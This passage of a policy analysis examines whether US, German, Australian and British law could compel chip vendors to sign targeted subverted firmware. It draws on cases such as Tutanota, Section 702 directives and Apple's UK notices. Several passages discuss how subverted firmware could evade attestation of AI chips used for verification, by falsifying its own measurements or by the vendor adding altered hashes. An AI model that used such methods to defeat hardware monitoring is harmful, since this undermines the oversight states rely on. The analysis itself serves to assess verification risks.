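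The order failed because Title III allows only "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service, and Berzon held that a complete loss of service exceeded that limit. While the FBI was listening, the navigation and roadside buttons did not work. If the driver pressed the emergency button or an airbag inflated, the system only sounded a tone on the open line. The FBI might not have heard it, since agents must stop listening when a conversation is irrelevant to their investigation.

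Judge Richard Tallman, dissenting, took the phrase to mean the least interference that still makes the interception possible. He also noted that nobody in the car was known to have tried to use the system. Berzon replied that a carpenter told to make a repair "with a minimum of expense" may not spend a million dollars, even if the job cannot be done for less. Both readings are plausible, but the choice between them would rarely help a chip vendor, because a covert operation needs the device to keep working normally, and subverted firmware that allows this would satisfy either judge.

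One of Berzon's footnotes would be more useful to a vendor. The company could perhaps have redesigned its system so that the FBI could listen without disabling anything, but she wrote that Title III did not require it to. On that reading, a court can use Title III to demand a function that already exists, but not to make a company rebuild its product. Title III also concerns the interception of communications, so it might cover a network card that copies traffic to the FBI, but probably not a processor that falsely reports what it has been computing.

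The public learned of the surveillance because the company appealed. The opinion names neither the company nor the target, and other details remained sealed. Stanford CIS's *Auto communications systems permit secret eavesdropping* (2003) relayed a newspaper's view that the ruling left "the door wide open" to such wiretaps. That seems right, since the majority's only objection would not apply to a car that could still make emergency calls during the surveillance. The company had also argued that customers might avoid its service if they knew about the eavesdropping, but the trial judge found too little evidence that this made the order unreasonably burdensome.

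### Tutanota's monitored mailbox

In October 2018, a court in Itzehoe ordered the German email provider Tutanota to give police unencrypted emails in real time, after blackmailers had used a Tutanota address to threaten local companies (Fortuna, 2019, *Court forces e-mail provider Tutanota to release unencrypted messages*). Tutanota cannot read messages between its own users, because they are encrypted end to end. Ordinary mail from other providers arrives in readable form, and Tutanota then encrypts it for storage. Investigators wanted copies made before that encryption.

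In 2020 the regional court in Cologne ordered Tutanota, an encrypted email provider, to monitor one mailbox in a blackmail case. Tutanota had until the end of the year to develop the monitoring function, and its plan to appeal did not postpone the deadline, according to CyberScoop's *German court forces encrypted email provider Tutanota to provide messages*. The company told HackRead that it had to copy the account's new incoming and outgoing mail before encrypting it. It still could not read messages that were encrypted end to end, and CyberScoop corrected its headline to remove the word "backdoor". The mailbox seemed to be out of use, according to Techdirt's *German Court Orders Encrypted Email Service Tutanota To Backdoor One Account* (2020), so the surveillance may have produced little.

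A German computer magazine and Tutanota's own statements made the order public. Tutanota's co-founder Matthias Pfau said that the order did not affect other users' mail but set a dangerous precedent. He objected on legal grounds that Tutanota did not provide a telecommunications service. A court in Hanover had agreed earlier that year, and the EU's highest court had reached a similar conclusion about Gmail in 2019. The Cologne court held that Tutanota was at least "involved in" providing such a service, but did not identify the service or its provider.

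Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against Tutanota in April 2021. Vavra, in *Court rules encrypted email provider Tutanota must monitor messages in blackmail case*, treated this as the appeal from Cologne, but the judgment itself, BGH (2021), concerns a separate investigation into terrorist financing and an order to monitor two mailboxes for three months. The company had told prosecutors that it could no longer comply because it had removed the monitoring capability. The court upheld the order anyway, reasoning that even if the company had no duty to keep equipment ready for surveillance, it had to make surveillance possible when a judge ordered it.

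A vendor that deleted its signing process for single devices to avoid orders would make them slower and more expensive to carry out but, by the German court's reasoning, not unlawful. The ruling is limited as a precedent because it applies to telecommunications and the judges did not say how much the company would have had to rebuild. They declined to discuss the duties more generally because Germany was about to change its telecommunications law.

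### Orders that never became public

None of these companies made chips, and none is known to have signed subverted firmware for a chosen customer's device. All three could do what the court wanted from their own servers or call centres, without installing anything. Each also provided some kind of communications service, so surveillance laws could apply to them that might not cover a company selling processors. The cases are useful evidence of how courts treat such demands and that an appeal may achieve little in time, but they do not confirm that a court can compel a targeted firmware update.

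These three cases involved other kinds of orders, and they also don't show how common such orders are. They became public because JAP published its source code, the car company took its case to an appeals court, and Tutanota spoke to journalists. All three objected to their orders, as Lavabit did. A company with closed software that complied without objecting would have left no comparable public trace. The ACLU considers it uncertain whether any government has sought an order for a malicious software update, so there could be none or a great many.

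Some companies that receive such orders may have no effective way to object. In *1 BvR 2317/25*, a recent case at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, companies had received a surveillance order concerning a named server system. The order described the suspected offence only in abstract terms and gave no other reasons. Prosecutors refused to show the companies the case file, and a regional court rejected their appeal, holding that they were not entitled to bring one. In 2021, however, the Federal Court of Justice had accepted that an email provider could challenge an order addressed to it.

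### Publishing the source code of verification hardware

The JAP case suggests that published source code can expose an order even when the company believes it must stay silent. Weimer suspected that the project had published the logging code deliberately, since keeping it private would have avoided the trouble. Such exposure would help a state that relies on a vendor's software, because nobody at the vendor would have to defy a gag order. However, JAP's programmers had labelled the function "crime detection", whereas a vendor under orders to deceive could disguise its change as an ordinary programming error. The ACLU warns that serious security flaws can be tiny.

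JAP's users also had no way to check that the servers were running the published code. Attestation could help with this if the vendor made its builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiled the source got exactly the same file. The relying state could then compile the firmware itself and compare its hash with the one in the device's report. A secret version would not match, even if nobody could work out what it did. The comparison would have to include settings as well as code, because in JAP's case the target was a setting. It would miss changes on the vendor's own servers, such as those that supply the expected hashes, so the relying state would need to calculate those hashes itself. It would also depend on the device measuring its firmware correctly.

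Publication can cause false alarms too. Greene had seen the suspicious lines and still blamed an innocent update, partly because the project had explained neither the lines nor the update. A similar mistake between rival states could lead one to accuse the other of sabotage over a routine bug fix. The vendor would need to explain each change, and the relying state would need time to examine it before anyone installed the firmware. Readers of JAP's code took more than seven weeks to expose a function that nobody had tried to disguise. Waiting that long would leave known flaws unpatched.

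## US national security letters and foreign-intelligence directives

The orders described so far came from judges in criminal investigations, but US national security agencies can also make demands of companies. The FBI can send a national security letter, a written demand for customer records, without asking a court. Until Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed in June 2026, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could issue directives under it requiring communications providers to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad. A national security letter cannot make a company write or sign firmware. A directive perhaps could, but no published ruling settles the point. Directives issued before the lapse still bind the companies that received them.

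### What a national security letter can demand

Section 2709 of title 18 of the US Code lets the FBI use national security letters to demand records from communications companies. A senior FBI official must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying, and the company must comply. No judge sees the letter beforehand, and it usually comes with a gag order.

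The FBI once asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, what it could request with a national security letter. The FBI wanted "subscriber information" to include a customer's date of birth or social security number. *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2008), the office's opinion, rejected that reading. It concluded that a company may give the FBI only a customer's name, address, length of service, and local and long-distance billing records in response to a letter. It interpreted "billing records" to include records of calls that the company could have charged for but did not. Providers also need not create records that they do not ordinarily keep, according to a 1993 congressional report that the opinion quoted.

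The records that the FBI can demand with a national security letter under section 2709 do not include signing keys, source code or lists of unpatched flaws. Firmware that nobody has written yet is not a record at all. Section 2709 also applies only to providers of communications services, which excludes a company that just sells chips. Similar statutes for banks and credit agencies also cover only records. The FBI could use a letter to learn who holds a particular internet account, which might help it choose a target for an update, but it would need some other power to obtain the update.

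People nevertheless often name national security letters as the way Washington would force a company to build a backdoor, partly because the FBI sends thousands of them a year and gag orders prevent outsiders from checking what the bureau requests. The bureau has also exceeded its authority in the past. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2007 that it had obtained telephone records with emergency letters that had no proper legal basis. Many people also use the name for any secret national-security demand, including FISA orders, which do require active help. A vendor's lawyers need to distinguish the two because they could safely refuse a national security letter that demanded a signature.

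### Challenges to the gag orders

The gag on recipients of national security letters originally had no time limit and no stated exception for talking to a lawyer. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, sued anonymously after receiving a letter in 2004. Congress amended the law in 2006 to let recipients consult a lawyer and ask a judge to lift the gag. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment requires the government to go to court itself and justify the gag if the recipient objects. Congress wrote a version of that procedure into law in 2015 and required periodic reviews of old gags. Merrill could not publish the full contents of his letter until the end of that year. In 2017 another appeals court upheld the revised system against a challenge by two companies.

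A recipient can therefore contest a gag, but Merrill's case shows how long that may take. Under separate secrecy rules, a FISA directive requires the company to keep the surveillance secret, and the directive's details are classified. Companies may publish the number of national-security demands they receive only in broad ranges that start at zero. A figure of "0 to 499" could mean one directive or several hundred, and would not show whether the government had asked for altered software in any.

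### How Section 702 directives work

Section 702 allowed the government to surveil non-Americans whom it reasonably believed to be abroad, without a separate court order for each target. Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a federal court that mostly sits in secret. The certification described the procedures for choosing targets and for handling what the agencies collected. If the court approved, the government could serve directives on companies and then send them "selectors", such as targets' email addresses or telephone numbers. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

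The wording of one directive is public because a company challenged it. It ordered the company and its officers, employees and agents to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the surveillance. The company had to keep the operation secret and cause "a minimum of interference" with the service it provided to the targets. A court had earlier relied on the same phrase about interference to rule against the FBI's use of a car's emergency system as a microphone.

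A company can ask the surveillance court to set aside or change a directive, and a judge must normally decide within 30 days. If the company refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to order compliance and to punish disobedience as contempt. Yahoo challenged a directive under an earlier version of the law and complied after losing in court. Documents released in 2014 show that the government had sought fines of $250,000 a day.

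### The 2022 ruling

The company that challenged its directive in 2022 accepted that some of its services made it a communications provider, but argued that others did not. Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed with the company in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Petition to Set Aside or Modify Directive* (2022). The government blacked out the company's name and nearly everything about the disputed service before releasing the opinion in August 2023. The New York Times later reported that the dispute concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

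Contreras looked at each service separately, because a company may be a provider when it runs email but not when it does something else. The law at that time covered telephone carriers, services that let users send or receive communications, remote computing services, and any "other communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or storage. He found that the disputed service did not let users communicate. He relied partly on several decisions holding that a mobile phone is not itself a communication service, even though its owner uses it to reach one. He also read the final category narrowly. General words at the end of a list normally cover only things similar to those before them, so in his view the category covered only businesses that provided a comparable communication service.

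A chip vendor would have had a good defence under that ruling. If the maker of a phone does not provide the services that people use on it, the maker of a processor in a data centre is even less likely to count as providing the services that run on it.

The government told Contreras that it needed the company's help to obtain "critical foreign intelligence". He answered that this need could not change the statute's meaning, and that if the government wanted a broader law, "its recourse is with Congress". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that three judges of the surveillance appeals court upheld his decision in 2023 and also noted that Congress could update the law.

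### The wider definition of 2024

Congress expanded the range of people and companies that a Section 702 directive can bind in April 2024, when it renewed the law for two years. It added any other "service provider" with access to equipment "that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The old category covered only a "communication service provider" with access to the communications themselves. Congress also added custodians. It exempted businesses that are primarily hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants.

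Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, warned that the government could now force an office's night cleaner or guard to insert a USB drive into a server. The Justice Department promised Congress in a letter that it would use the new category only for the type of company in the 2022 case. The statute does not contain this limit, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the department is keeping its promise because the type of company is officially classified.

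The words might well cover a chip vendor. Servers use AI chips to process and temporarily store data, and network cards to transmit it. Vendors also provide services, including firmware updates and technical support, and NVIDIA runs the servers that supply expected values for attestation. The government would have more trouble showing "access", since a vendor normally has no physical or remote control over a chip it has sold. But Contreras himself remarked that "access" can mean the ability to enter a system even if nobody uses it. In his example, Frank has access to a database he has not logged in to. A vendor whose signed updates install automatically arguably has that kind of access. The exemptions also help the government, because Congress would have had little reason to exempt restaurants from a definition that covered only communications companies.

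A vendor could argue that it sells goods, and that running an update server does not give it access to every chip it has sold. In an isolated data centre, the operator carries the update in and decides whether to install it. The vendor could also ask the court to consider each of its activities separately, as Contreras did, and to treat its chip sales as outside the law even if its cloud service is covered. This defence seems sound for a company that only sells hardware, but it is much weaker for one that manages customers' machines remotely. A vendor that rents out computing power would probably have been a provider even under the old definition, at least for that part of its business.

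The change affects verification even if it does not cover vendors. The government can now compel a data-centre operator much more easily. An operator can install firmware, open a server or connect a device to the network, but it cannot produce the vendor's signature. To run subverted firmware, the government would still need the vendor's help, a stolen key or an unpatched flaw.

### Whether "assistance" could include a signature

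Read literally, "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" could cover each of the four demands that a government might make of a vendor. A list of unpatched flaws and a signing key are both information, and writing or signing code is assistance. The vendor's help must be necessary, which is much easier to show when a chip accepts only firmware signed by its vendor. The government made the same argument about necessity against Apple under the All Writs Act.

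The law limits this assistance to what serves an "acquisition" of foreign intelligence information. Firmware that copied a target's data and sent it to an American agency would acquire information, but firmware that only made a chip report false figures or shut it down would not. The limit is less clear for firmware that does both. Because the company must protect the secrecy of the surveillance, the government could argue that spying firmware has to hide itself from attestation. Under that argument, a false report would be part of the assistance, even though the law gives no general power to order one.

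Contreras's opinion contains another possible limit, in a passage that the government partly redacted. An earlier ruling had described help that companies could give "because of their operation" as providers. Contreras wrote that this ruling did not establish that a provider could be compelled to give help unrelated to some aspect of its business. On that approach, a cloud company might have to copy a customer's stored files but not sign firmware for chips that another part of the company had sold. The passage is too incomplete to settle the matter, and signing is more closely connected to a vendor's update service than to a cloud service.

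Section 702 also may not cover data collection that takes place abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes it as authority for surveillance conducted domestically against people abroad. Typically, an American email company copies a foreigner's messages from its own servers. Subverted firmware in a Chinese data centre would collect the data in China. The government could answer that the compelled help would still happen in the United States, because the vendor would sign the firmware in California. A judge who applied Contreras's method would probably want clearer words from Congress before accepting such an unusual use. But in most cases no judge would consider the question unless the vendor objected.

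### Surveillance orders for individual targets

FISA also lets the surveillance court issue orders against individual targets, and this part of the Act has not lapsed. The government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the place or facility under surveillance. The judge hears only from the government. The order can require a communications carrier, landlord, custodian or "other specified person" to provide "all information, facilities, or technical assistance necessary".

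A chip vendor could be a "specified person" without providing any communications service, so the argument over definitions is largely irrelevant. In 2022, Contreras noted that Congress had used broader language in other surveillance laws to describe who must help, and he took this as evidence that Section 702 was narrower. The government redacted his examples, but the clause for individual orders fits his description.

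FISA has a parallel procedure for secret physical searches, with a similar duty to assist. The Act defines such a search to include an intrusion into property that is meant to result in the "alteration of information, material, or property". Among the American powers discussed here, this wording comes closest to describing a change to someone's firmware. However, the definition covers only intrusions within the United States. The provisions on electronic surveillance also mostly concern communications that the government intercepts in the United States or devices that it uses there. Individual orders reach more companies than Section 702 did, but these limits make them poorly suited to chips in a foreign data centre.

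One reported case suggests that the surveillance court has accepted changes to software. In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built a program in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for a set of characters that US intelligence wanted. According to Reuters, Yahoo's security team found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. The New York Times then reported that the court had issued an individual order, and that Yahoo had adapted its existing filters for spam and child sexual abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading. If the newspaper accounts are right, Yahoo changed its software for the government without telling its security team. But it made the change on its own servers, as JAP and Tutanota did, and did not sign any software for customers' devices.

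The Attorney General can authorise surveillance for up to a year without going to the court if it targets communications sent by means that only foreign powers use, or technical intelligence from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. An embassy's equipment might qualify. The Attorney General can direct only communications carriers to help with this surveillance, so the provision does not reach chip vendors.

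### The repeal of June 2026

Section 702 ended on 12 June 2026 under an automatic repeal clause. The House had failed to pass a short-term extension shortly before the deadline, as ABC News' *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026) reported. Democrats had opposed renewal since President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

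Surveillance continued because the law preserves any "order, authorization, or directive" until its own expiry date. The Congressional Research Service explains that the surveillance court can still enforce those directives and punish companies that disobey, while companies that comply remain protected from lawsuits. The court reached a similar conclusion in 2008, after the predecessor of Section 702 expired. Lawmakers and their staff have said that the court approved the latest one-year authorisation in March 2026. The order has not been published, but the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

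The law plainly preserves directives already issued, but it is less clear whether the government could now serve a first directive on a chip vendor that had none in June. The government might argue that the surviving authorisation lets it issue new directives until that authorisation expires. The vendor could answer that Congress listed directives separately because it meant to preserve only existing ones. Any court ruling on this might stay secret for months or years.

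In November the government pressed Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that some Democrats backed this plan even though their party's incoming majority would probably reform the law. Advocacy groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026). Congress had not settled the question by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reported no later decision.

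The main public dispute is over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. A warrant requirement would not protect a foreign state. A less prominent proposal, to narrow the definition of a provider, matters more here. One Senate bill would both narrow the definition and require warrants, while a House bill would restore the law unchanged, including the 2024 definition.

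If Congress lets the current authorisation expire, the government will generally need individual orders. Two senior Republican senators asked the administration in June to identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could tell agencies to spy abroad by their own means, but it probably could not force a private company to sign firmware without a statute.

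### What a relying state can infer

A US search warrant generally does not apply abroad, which limits what a court can do under the All Writs Act. Section 702, by contrast, allowed the targeting only of foreigners abroad. The staff of a Chinese data centre and the officials who supervise it could all have been lawful targets, and they probably will be again if Congress restores the law. A relying state should therefore treat leaks from American-made chips on its own territory as the risk this law comes closest to permitting. It has reason to be especially careful with chips or monitoring devices that hold secrets and can send data out of the building.

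Section 702 did not provide a basis for falsifying reports from American data centres, because it did not allow the government to target people in the United States and because deceiving a treaty partner is not an acquisition of intelligence. An American government that wanted to hide a violation would have to find another legal basis or a vendor willing to help. The exception may be equipment that China itself placed in an American data centre. China is a foreign power under FISA, so the surveillance court could authorise the government to intercept what that equipment sent to China and could order its manufacturer to help. Intercepting the data would not by itself falsify it, but could show American officials what the monitors had detected.

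China could learn little from the lack of known cases. Outsiders know about the 2022 dispute because a company objected and the government later released the opinion, but readers still cannot tell what the service was. If a chip vendor fought a directive to sign firmware, a relying state might hear of it a year or more later, with the product's name blacked out.

In July 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to American companies, partly because Section 702 did not adequately limit surveillance of non-Americans or give them rights they could enforce in court. The judges assessed what the law allowed and did not need proof that a specific company had handed over a specific European's data. A state deciding whether to trust American verification hardware could likewise base its decision on what US law allows.

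A state buying American chips would also have to allow for the law changing while the chips are in use. A state that bought them in late 2023, after the government had released Contreras's narrow reading of the statute, would have lost much of the protection it gave by April 2024, long before the chips were due for replacement.

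## Capability notices in Australia and the United Kingdom

Part 15 of Australia's Telecommunications Act 1997, added in December 2018, mentions almost everything that a targeted firmware update involves. It applies to companies that make data processing devices or update software, and officials can use it to compel these companies to install software and help hide covert operations. Its main safeguard is a ban on "systemic" weaknesses, but the ban exempts weaknesses aimed at one person's equipment. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is vaguer about chips and contains no such ban. It is better known because the Home Office used it against Apple.

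### Which companies Australia can order

Section 317C lists fifteen kinds of "designated communications provider", several of which do not provide communications. One makes or supplies components for equipment that customers connect to a telecommunications network. Another makes, supplies, installs or maintains data processing devices. A third develops, supplies or updates software that could run on a computer likely to be connected to a network in Australia. The last two must be "constitutional corporations", a term that includes foreign companies. A chip vendor such as NVIDIA would fit all three descriptions, so it could not argue that it is not a communications provider, a defence that might protect it in an American court.

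The vendor's better argument is that the targeted chips are outside the Australian market. An Australian agency can demand only help connected with a company's "eligible activities", which for a hardware maker means devices for use, or likely use, in Australia. The Department of Home Affairs' guide for companies, *Industry assistance under Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act 1997*, explains that the help must relate to what the company offers in that market. A chip model sold only in China would therefore fall outside the hardware category.

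The software category is looser, covering updates to any software that could run on a networked computer in Australia. A vendor may well ship the same firmware worldwide, so an ordinary image sent only to a data centre in Shanghai might qualify, but an image locked to one chip there might not, because no computer in Australia could run it.

### What the vendor might have to do

Section 317E lists the kinds of help that agencies can seek. These matter most to a chip vendor:

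- providing technical information;
- installing, maintaining, testing or using software or equipment;
- helping an agency gain access to a data processing device;
- helping to test, modify, develop or maintain a technology or capability;
- modifying a service that the company provides;
- concealing that someone has acted covertly under a legal power.

The list does not mention signatures, but a vendor's firmware must be signed before it can be installed. An agency could plausibly use these entries to make a vendor write and sign subverted firmware, or sign code that the agency wrote. "Technical information" could also include a list of unpatched flaws, although the Act does not allow agencies to stop a company from fixing a systemic weakness.

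The entry on concealment does not cover "making a false or misleading statement" or dishonest conduct, a limit that could matter for attestation. A vendor told to assure a foreign government that its firmware was clean could rely on this limit to refuse. It is less clear whether a false report generated by a chip counts as a statement by anyone. The Department of Home Affairs lists deleting an audit log from a customer's device as an example of permitted concealment, so the government evidently thinks a company may remove evidence as long as it does not lie. On that view, firmware could omit an event from its records but could not invent one. The limit applies only to the entry on concealment, so an agency might argue that it was merely asking the vendor to install software.

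An agency still needs a warrant for anything that would ordinarily require one, and the vendor then helps carry out the warrant. Police get interception warrants from judges or members of a tribunal. The domestic security agency, ASIO, usually gets its warrants from the Attorney-General, who also signs capability notices. One minister can therefore approve both ASIO's spying and the vendor's part in it, without a judge.

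### Requests, assistance notices and capability notices

Part 15 has one voluntary instrument and two compulsory ones. The heads of two other intelligence agencies can use only the voluntary one. These agencies are ASIS, which spies abroad, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. The figures in the table come from the latest annual report, the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 and Part 15* (2026).

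| Instrument | Who gives it | What it does | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | Head of ASIO, ASIS, ASD or a police or crime agency | Asks for voluntary help | 60 | 58 |
| Technical assistance notice | Head of ASIO or a police or crime agency; state forces need the federal police commissioner's approval | Compels help that the company can already give | 2 | 0 |
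| Technical capability notice | Attorney-General, at an agency's request and with the communications minister's approval | Compels help, or the building of a new ability to help | 0 | 0 |

A vendor that already signs debug tokens for individual devices could receive an assistance notice, which a police chief or the head of ASIO can issue without involving a minister. Only a capability notice can require a vendor without such a process to create one.

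Before giving a capability notice, the Attorney-General must normally allow the company at least 28 days to comment, though this period can be shorter in urgent cases. The company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, who must give most weight to whether the notice would create a systemic weakness. The Attorney-General must consider their report but need not follow it. When a notice expires, the Attorney-General can give a new one.

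The company can also complain to an oversight body or ask a court to review the decision. If it refuses to comply, it faces a civil penalty of up to 47,619 penalty units. The government's guide gives this as about A$10 million, based on the 2018 value of a unit, which has since risen. That is a small sum for a large chip maker, and a court injunction would probably put more pressure on it. The company has a defence if the notice requires it to act in a foreign country and doing so would break that country's law. The defence would therefore depend on American law for signing firmware in California and on Chinese law for installing it in Shanghai.

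Disclosing a notice or request is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Exceptions allow a company to get legal advice, go to court and complain to the oversight bodies. It may also publish exactly how many notices and requests of each type it received over a period of at least six months. These counts are more informative than the broad ranges American companies can publish about national-security demands, but they do not show what any agency wanted.

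### Whether one chip's firmware is a "systemic weakness"

Under section 317ZG, neither kind of notice can require a company to build a systemic weakness into a form of electronic protection, which includes authentication as well as encryption. The section also rules out requiring any new ability to decrypt, or anything that makes "systemic methods of authentication or encryption less effective". A notice has no legal effect to the extent that it would require any of these things. The same limits apply to voluntary requests.

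The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that "affects a whole class of technology". It excludes a weakness "selectively introduced to one or more target technologies" connected with a particular person, even if the agency does not know who that person is. Target technologies include a particular data processing device and a "particular update of software" installed on a computer that the person uses.

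Under this wording, firmware signed to run on one suspect's chip is probably not a systemic weakness. The exemption may also cover far more than one chip, because Australian statutes normally treat a company as a person and the Act sets no maximum number of target technologies. An agency could argue that subverting all 10,000 chips in one operator's data centre is still selective because they all belong to the same operator.

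The Act also forbids a selective weakness, even one aimed at a single person, if it would be likely to jeopardise the security of information that anyone else holds. Under the Act, this means creating "a material risk" that an unauthorised third party could access otherwise secure information. A firmware image that would run on any chip of the same model if it leaked seems to create such a risk, and binding the signature to one device removes most of it. Agencies therefore have a legal reason to prefer the most precisely targeted updates. Updates to chips that many cloud customers share are harder to justify, because a weakness created for the agency might expose the other customers to somebody else.

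The Australian government describes the ban more broadly than the Act does. In its guide, it assures companies that agencies cannot ask for "so-called 'backdoors'" in software or hardware. The Department of Home Affairs' *The Assistance and Access Act*, a shorter summary, adds that the prohibitions rule out keys for law enforcement. This description is accurate if a backdoor means a way into everyone's devices, but misleading if the word also covers a hidden function in one customer's device, because the definition exempts such functions.

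Critics have long objected that the Act never defines a "class of technology", which could mean all phones, one brand or a single model. They also doubt that a weakness can be limited to its intended targets. Apple told the Australian parliament in 2018, while the bill was under discussion, that any process that weakens protection for one user weakens it for everyone. The company had made a similar argument against the FBI in 2016. James Renwick, then the government's independent reviewer of national security laws, recommended in 2020 that an independent body led by a retired judge approve compulsory notices. As of April 2025, the Act still gave the Attorney-General the power to sign capability notices.

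Apple's objection is too broad as a reading of the statute, because parliament plainly meant to allow some targeted weaknesses. It is stronger as an argument about material risk. If a vendor kept the subverted code, a thief could study it, and engineers who had done the work once could do it again. A vendor could make this argument to the two assessors and then to a court. The government would presumably answer, as the US Department of Justice did in 2016, that a company that can protect its signing key can also protect one more piece of code. No Australian court appears to have ruled on the question.

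Demanding the signing key itself would be much harder to defend, because giving an agency a key that can sign for every device makes authentication less reliable for all of them, whichever one it is targeting. Australian law therefore seems to protect a vendor's key better than American law, since a US court punished Lavabit for withholding its key.

The same ban might apply to hiding subverted firmware from attestation. If the vendor added the altered image's hash to a list of expected values that every customer uses, it would be telling all of them to accept subverted firmware as genuine, which arguably weakens a systemic method of authentication. The ban would not help if the firmware could falsify its own measurement, because the vendor would not need to change the list.

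### What the Australian figures leave out

The two assistance notices of 2023–24 were the federal police's first, and only the New South Wales police had used the compulsory power before then, according to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*. New South Wales made 43 of the 58 voluntary requests in 2024–25. That year, 23 requests concerned homicide and related offences and 11 illegal drugs.

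These figures cover police and crime agencies but leave out the intelligence agencies, which would be more likely to want subverted chips. ASIO could have given assistance notices, or obtained capability notices through the Attorney-General, that don't appear in the table.

The high proportion of voluntary requests also matters because a relying state that studied only the compulsory powers would underestimate what a willing vendor could lawfully do for Australian spies. A company that agrees to a voluntary request and its staff get immunity from civil lawsuits for what they do under it. The company may do things that are not on the section 317E list. ASIS can ask for help in the interests of Australia's foreign relations or economic well-being, purposes for which nobody can give a compulsory notice.

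### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

In Britain the Home Secretary can give a technical capability notice to a "relevant operator" under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that is challenging the power, describes these notices as secret orders compelling companies to change their services so that the government can use its surveillance powers. A notice does not itself authorise surveillance, for which the agencies need a warrant. To alter someone's device, they would need a warrant for "equipment interference", the Act's term for hacking.

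Relevant operators are postal and telecommunications operators. Telecommunications operators include anyone who provides a telecommunications service to people in Britain, or who controls or provides a telecommunications system that is at least partly in Britain. A system includes its equipment. The definition easily covers Apple, which runs messaging and cloud storage services. A company that only sells processors probably falls outside it. A company that makes network equipment and runs online services for its customers would have a weaker argument that it falls outside.

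The demands listed in section 253 fit firmware less well than the Australian ones. They include obligations about equipment that an operator owns or runs, and obligations to remove electronic protection that the operator has applied. A vendor no longer owns the chips it has sold, though a cloud company owns the ones in its data centres. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the Act allows notices that require companies abroad to do work abroad.

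A senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, must approve the Home Secretary's decision before the notice takes effect. Australia has no equivalent step. However, the British Act does not forbid systemic weaknesses. The Home Secretary must consider cost and technical feasibility and find the notice necessary and proportionate, and the judge reviews that conclusion. In principle, a notice that weakened security for millions of people could be approved if the government's reasons were strong enough.

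A company that objects can refer the notice back to the Home Secretary, who must consult a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner before confirming, changing or withdrawing it. The company need not carry out the disputed requirements during this review, but a 2024 amendment bars it from making changes that would reduce the government's existing access. It can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. It may not reveal that the notice exists without the Home Secretary's permission.

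The 2024 amendment also allows the Home Secretary to require selected operators to tell the government before making certain changes to their services. A company under such an order might have to disclose a planned safeguard against compelled signing, which would give the government time to issue a capability notice before the company adopted it.

### The British notices to Apple

The dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of its iCloud storage service that keeps the encryption keys on the user's devices. Apple therefore cannot read the stored data, even if it receives a warrant. The first notice, which Apple received in early 2025, reportedly required the company to keep a way of reading such data. According to a court filing mentioned in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the demand covered iCloud customers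 anywhere in the world.

In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. It could not explain why, but said it had "never built a backdoor or master key", The Record reported. Apple also complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Home Office wanted even the existence of the case kept secret. The tribunal refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), a ruling of 7 April that made public Apple's challenge to the power to issue capability notices. The judges did not confirm that Apple had received one.

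Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals then brought their own claim. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the tribunal planned a seven-day hearing for early 2026 on "assumed facts". This would have let lawyers argue in public about a hypothetical notice while the government stayed silent about the real one.

American pressure changed the case before that hearing. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' protected data. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Privacy International describes this order as aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's complaint because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026.

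The government continued to "neither confirm nor deny" that any notice existed. In February 2026, the ICO, Britain's information regulator, upheld the Home Office's refusal to answer a freedom of information request on the subject in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

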